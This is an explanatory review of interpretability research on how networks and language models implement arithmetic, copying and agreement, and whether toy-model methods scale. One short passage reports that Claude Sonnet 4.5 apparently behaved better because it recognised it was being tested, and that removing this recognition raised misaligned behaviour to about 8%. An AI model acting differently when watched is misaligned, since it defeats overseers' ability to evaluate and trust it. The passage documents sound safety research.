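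Thirteen of the 22 directions have no direct influence on the next digit the model writes, yet they still identify the whole answer. When two answers shared a first digit, such as 52 and 57, copying these directions from the run for 57 into the run for 52 left the 5 unchanged and made 7 the most likely next digit in 77.6% of trials. The model has therefore worked out the last digit before writing the first, as it must if a carry could change the first digit. The researchers report the same pattern in Ministral-3-14B. Their experiments do not show how the model combines the two numbers to get the answer.

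### Longer numbers and newer models

A model may also use different components as numbers get longer. In *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models*, Sun, Sun and Shepard (2024) tested Gemma-2-2b on sums of numbers with one to eight digits. For each of the 64 combinations of lengths, they patched attention heads in 1,000 pairs of questions and recorded how much each head raised the probability of the correct answer. The important heads differed between sums of equally long numbers, sums in which one number had a single digit, and all other sums.

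Sun and colleagues interpret this as a switch between algorithms, but different heads can carry out the same algorithm. Huang and colleagues, for instance, extracted the same program from small networks that had kept different connections. Sun and colleagues also left the MLPs out of their patching because they expected them mainly to retrieve facts. Studies of other models found that MLPs perform most of the computation in addition, so a single algorithm in the MLPs could have gone unnoticed.

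Most published reverse-engineering studies of arithmetic examine models well behind the 2026 frontier. GPT-2-XL dates from 2019, GPT-J from 2021 and the Llama 3 models from 2024. Gemma4-12B-it is recent but small, with 12 billion parameters. Several studies also told the model to output only a number, so they don't show how a model calculates when it can write out intermediate steps.

### Induction heads

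Outside arithmetic, the induction head is the clearest case of a mechanism that recurs in language models. It is the two-step copying mechanism that Huang and colleagues recovered from small networks. When a text contains "Ada Lovelace" and later "Ada" again, the induction head raises the score of "Lovelace" as the next word. It also works for names that never appeared in training, because it depends only on matching tokens.

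Kantamneni and Tegmark cite a 2022 study by Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, which found that induction heads are the main driver of in-context learning, a model's ability to use information in its prompt without changing its weights. Names and phrases often repeat in ordinary text, so learning this mechanism helps a model predict it. Learning to compose long sequences of permutations helps much less, and Li and colleagues fine-tuned their language models on that task before studying how the models performed it.

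## Whether the methods carry over to large models

The methods that uncovered algorithms in small networks might work on large language models even if those models use none of the same algorithms. If the methods don't work, the small cases could still show researchers which kinds of evidence to trust. Some mechanisms, such as induction heads, occur in networks of every size, but this does not establish either claim.

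### What made the small cases tractable

Small networks give researchers several advantages that are mostly missing in a large language model.

| Advantage | Network that adds modulo 113 | Large language model |
|---|---|---|
| An exact rule gives the correct output | Yes | Only for narrow tasks |
| Researchers can test every input | 12,769 inputs | About 10⁴⁷ prompts of ten tokens, with a vocabulary of 50,000 |
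| The network does one task | Yes | Many tasks share the same weights |
| Researchers know suitable mathematics in advance | Fourier analysis | Rarely |
| One team can examine the parts by hand | 512 neurons and four heads | Billions of parameters |

Researchers can regain some of the advantages of small algorithmic tasks by asking a narrower question about a large model. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested GPT-J on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers below 100, where the rule is exact and periodic patterns are an obvious thing to look for. Their explanation covers only those prompts, and the neurons it describes may have other functions in other text.

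The lack of suitable mathematics is harder to fix. Even in a small network, Nguyen found no clear frequencies for multiplication until he put the numbers in discrete-logarithm order, and nobody knows a comparable ordering for most of what a language model represents. Automation can replace some of the manual work, but Huang and colleagues' decompiler already starts from 16 million lines for a four-layer network.

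### Simplified models on unfamiliar inputs

When researchers can't test every input, they have to assume that an explanation checked on a sample holds elsewhere. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested this assumption on bracket matching. (Friedman had also worked on the restricted transformers that convert to Python.)

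Friedman and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on 200,000 strings with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. An attention head gets its scores by comparing a query vector at the current position with a key vector at each position. They collected the second layer's keys and queries on 1,000 training strings and simplified them in two ways. The first kept only the few directions along which the vectors varied most. The second sorted the vectors into clusters and replaced each vector with the centre of its cluster. They then ran the network with the simplified vectors and compared its predictions with those of the original network.

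The strings ([]) and {()} have the same structure but different bracket types. On structures seen in training, a simplified version with only four dimensions made the same predictions as the original nearly 100% of the time. On new structures, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified version often disagreed with it. The strongest directions seem to capture coarse features, such as whether the depth is odd or even. The simplification loses finer distinctions between depths because they account for less of the variation, but the network needs them for harder strings.

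Another simplification, which used no data, gave all of a head's attention to the highest-scoring position. It matched the original well except on strings nested more deeply than in training, where it was slightly more accurate. An explanation can therefore overestimate as well as underestimate how well a network generalises.

Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps in four-layer transformers trained to predict the next character of Java functions. When they simplified a single attention head, the predictions matched the original model's more often on Java than on JavaScript, PHP or Go. More deeply nested Java code showed no such gap, perhaps because other features of human-written code also indicate which bracket comes next. Simplifying a head that appears to be an induction head had the largest effect. Reducing its keys and queries from 64 dimensions to 16 lowered agreement on repeated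 words to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in a language the model wasn't trained on.

These models are small, and the experiments simplified only one component at a time, but they show why testing every input matters. When Nanda and colleagues replaced neurons with formulas, they could check the result on every pair of numbers. For a language model, a good match on one set of prompts may not hold on others.

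### Circuit tracing on a known mechanism

Circuit tracing is a partly automated method that Lindsey and colleagues used to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. It replaces a model's MLPs with cross-layer transcoders. A transcoder reads the input to one MLP and predicts the outputs of that MLP and all later ones, using a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The method then draws a graph of how the active features influence each other and the answer.

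Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* tested circuit tracing on GPT-2 Small, using a task that researchers had already explained. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", the model should continue with a number above 11. In 2023, Hanna, Liu and Variengien found MLP neurons that raise the scores of years later than the one in the prompt and lower the scores of earlier years.

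Goodfire, an interpretability company, trained transcoders with 589,824 features in total. It selected the most influential features using the single prompt above, then examined their effects across about 100 prompts with different years. Many of these features favoured larger numbers, as expected, and Goodfire found them without the laborious experiments of the original study.

The details matched less well. One of the top features mainly promoted numbers above 60, whatever year the prompt contained, so it would promote 62 even when the year was 90. Another affected the answer only when the year was 11, which is more like an entry in a lookup table than a comparison. A third promoted small numbers, the opposite of what the task requires. Goodfire also found a feature that promotes even numbers after odd years. In ordinary text, this feature responds before the second half of a contrast,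 such as "pros and cons".

Some of this mismatch may come from choosing features with one prompt, and Goodfire suggests that combining several prompts might give a cleaner circuit. The transcoders are also imperfect copies of the MLPs, with a token accuracy of 59%. The earlier explanation is only partial, so it doesn't provide a complete ground truth as a compiled program would. The test shows that circuit tracing finds relevant parts of the mechanism, but not that the graph describes the model's algorithm. If transcoders tend to divide one smooth comparison into many narrow features, the choice of tool could affect whether researchers see a general algorithm or a collection of heuristics.

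### Shared cores in different models

Another approach is to look for what independently trained networks have in common. Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, introduces a method for finding a small subspace of a layer's activations that controls a task. If each row of H holds the activations for one input, and the rows of J hold the sensitivity of the outputs to those activations, the method computes the singular value decomposition of

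HJᵀ

and keeps the strongest components. These correspond to directions that both vary between inputs and affect the output. The subspace counts as an algorithmic core if the network still performs the task with only that subspace and falls to about chance without it.

Schiffman first applied the method to small networks, including three transformers that add modulo 53. He fitted a matrix to the change in the core when 1 is added. In the Clock algorithm, adding 1 turns every circle by a fixed angle, so the matrix should have eigenvalues of size 1. They reached this size when the networks grokked. Schiffman therefore found rotation without assuming that the network used waves. The method still relied on knowledge of the task, because he chose "add 1" as the step to examine. For multiplication, the useful step would presumably be multiplying by a number whose powers give all the others.

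When training continued with weight decay, the cores grew from about 15 dimensions to 50 as the networks used more frequencies. Schiffman argues that this happens because sharing the work among frequencies reduces the total size of the weights. Two equally useful frequencies at half strength give the same lead as one at full strength, but the sum of their squares is ½² + ½² = ½ instead of 1. He suggests analysing a network soon after it generalises, while its core is still compact. The growth doesn't happen in every set-up, since Nanda and colleagues' network still had five key frequencies after 40,000 steps with weight decay.

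Schiffman then studied six pretrained language models, from GPT-2 Small to a version of Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters. In each model, the core for subject-verb agreement had a single dimension. He measured how often a model preferred plural verbs more strongly after a plural subject than after a singular one, where chance is 0.5. The score was at least 0.91 with only the core left in place and at most 0.10 with the core reversed. After "The key next to the cabinets", reversing the core lowered the probability of "is" from 0.51 to 0.01 and raised that of "are" from 0.06 to 0.75. Positions along this dimension also correlated between models from different families, at 0.62 to 0.94.

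A harder task was to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". One core at the end of the sentence could control the answer, but removing it left the behaviour largely intact. Schiffman also had to remove a second core, at the repeated name, to bring performance close to chance. The two cores together had between 16 and 143 dimensions, depending on the model. Schiffman fitted a matrix in one model to predict the core at the end of the sentence from the core at the repeated name. When transferred to another model, the matrix explained an average of 60% of how the core at the end responded to a change at the repeated name, compared with 77% for that model's own matrix.

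This is the strongest of these tests that the methods carry over, because the same procedure worked on toy networks and on models with billions of parameters, and interventions supported the results. But it explained the large models in less detail. In modular addition, the core revealed rotation. In the language models, it showed where a variable such as grammatical number is held and that this variable controls the verb, but not how the model works out the number from the sentence. Schiffman acknowledges that necessity, sufficiency and control do not fully describe a mechanism. The method also needs a precise question and suitable prompts, and for agreement it finds largely the same direction as simply comparing activations on singular and plural prompts.

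### What success on a toy task predicts

Stephen Casper and other critics argue that toy problems are a fundamentally easier kind of problem. To explain a network, researchers have to propose a program that it might be running and then test it. Proposing the program resembles program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs to meet a specification, which has not scaled to large problems. A person can easily write the program for a toy task, so success there may not help with tasks for which nobody can, and those are the tasks for which people most need neural networks. *The Story So Far*, a commentary on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes strategies that worked on artificially simple models and then failed on real language models.

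Finding a good hypothesis was not always easy, even for small models. Nanda and Lieberum did not predict the Clock algorithm, and researchers proposed two incomplete accounts of permutation composition before a third account combined them. However, these researchers knew the exact task and could look for an answer in well-developed mathematics. This supports the critics' view that the main difficulty in large models is finding good hypotheses.

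Defenders answer that a method has to work on problems with known answers before anyone can trust it on other problems. They also point out that simplified problems have often led to useful theories in other sciences. *Which Circuit is it?*, a series of experiments on toy models, adds that researchers can sometimes list every possible subcircuit of such a model. Méloux and colleagues needed this kind of exhaustive search to show that several explanations of one network can pass the same causal test.

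The two positions are compatible, since a test can be necessary without predicting success on harder problems. Warnings about evidence carry over to large models more easily than methods do. Darade and Thorat's misleading probe results are a reason for caution about probes in networks of any size, but finding out how often probes mislead researchers who study large models requires tests on those models.

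### Pragmatic and ambitious aims

Researchers also disagree about whether complete explanations are worth pursuing. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda, the first author of the 2023 study of modular addition, announced that his team at Google DeepMind had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. The team now chooses problems it considers critical to the safety of advanced AI and measures its progress with proxy tasks, objective tasks on today's models that stand in for the final goal.

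The useful results so far came from partial understanding. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives an example from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%, apparently because it recognised that it was being tested. Without knowing the model's full algorithm, researchers found a direction in its activations associated with this recognition and subtracted it, and the rate rose to about 8%.

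The team also draws on its own work with sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many rarely active features. It spent much of 2024 on them and tracked how accurately they reconstructed the activations, but found it hard to say what a smaller error meant for understanding. The team learned more from proxy tasks. For example, it had expected classifiers built on these features to work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not.

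The post does not consider toy models or GPT-2 Small generally useful places to start, because their quirks may not occur in frontier models. It says such projects can be valuable but holds them to a higher standard. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, calls the most ambitious vision "probably dead". The post, however, doesn't rule out that ambitious goals could succeed with time, and it describes disagreement within the team about how much basic research to do.

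One reader objected in a comment on the post that people usually can't foresee the use of an important scientific discovery, so requiring a route to impact could steer researchers away from the best questions. According to the post, some researchers should follow their curiosity, but too many already do.

ARC takes the ambitious side but argues that researchers have put too much effort into partly understanding very complex models and too little into fully understanding slightly complex ones. Language models can easily do the tasks in AlgZoo, so ARC considers explaining AlgZoo's small networks practically a prerequisite for explaining a language model completely. ARC's difficulty in explaining a network with 432 parameters, despite earlier work on modular addition and groups, suggests that the field is far from that goal.

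A common objection to full explanation is that a large model contains too much detail about the world for anyone to hold in mind. ARC's mechanistic estimates partly avoid this objection because they don't have to be readable, but then their success would not give people the kind of understanding that a pencil-and-paper algorithm does. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* is more hopeful that frontier systems can be made understandable, though this is the stated belief of a company working on the problem.

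### Evidence that would move each side

The pragmatic position allows complex methods when they beat simple ones on an important task. A strong result would be to use a reverse-engineered mechanism to predict a failure in a current model that prompting, probes and steering do not predict. The failure would have to occur on inputs that researchers had not used to find the mechanism. If complex methods repeatedly did not beat these simpler ones, the case for the pivot would be stronger.

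ARC's challenge to match random sampling on its 432-parameter network is a more specific test of the ambitious plan. Because one estimate could be close by luck, ARC proposes averaging the error over many copies of the network with noise added to their weights, or over networks trained from different random seeds. Success would show that full explanation can work on networks larger than the tiniest ones, but not that it can work on networks with billions of parameters. Continued failure would be evidence against the plan, and ARC says its collection may help researchers "reckon with the magnitude of the challenge".

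Answering Casper's objection requires a different test, in which a method has to propose the algorithm without a person supplying it. Researchers could develop such a method on small networks, fix its settings, and apply it to a pretrained model on a task for which they have no algorithm in mind. If the proposed algorithm also predicted the model's answers on new kinds of prompts, the work on small networks would have helped with proposing algorithms, the step that critics consider hardest.
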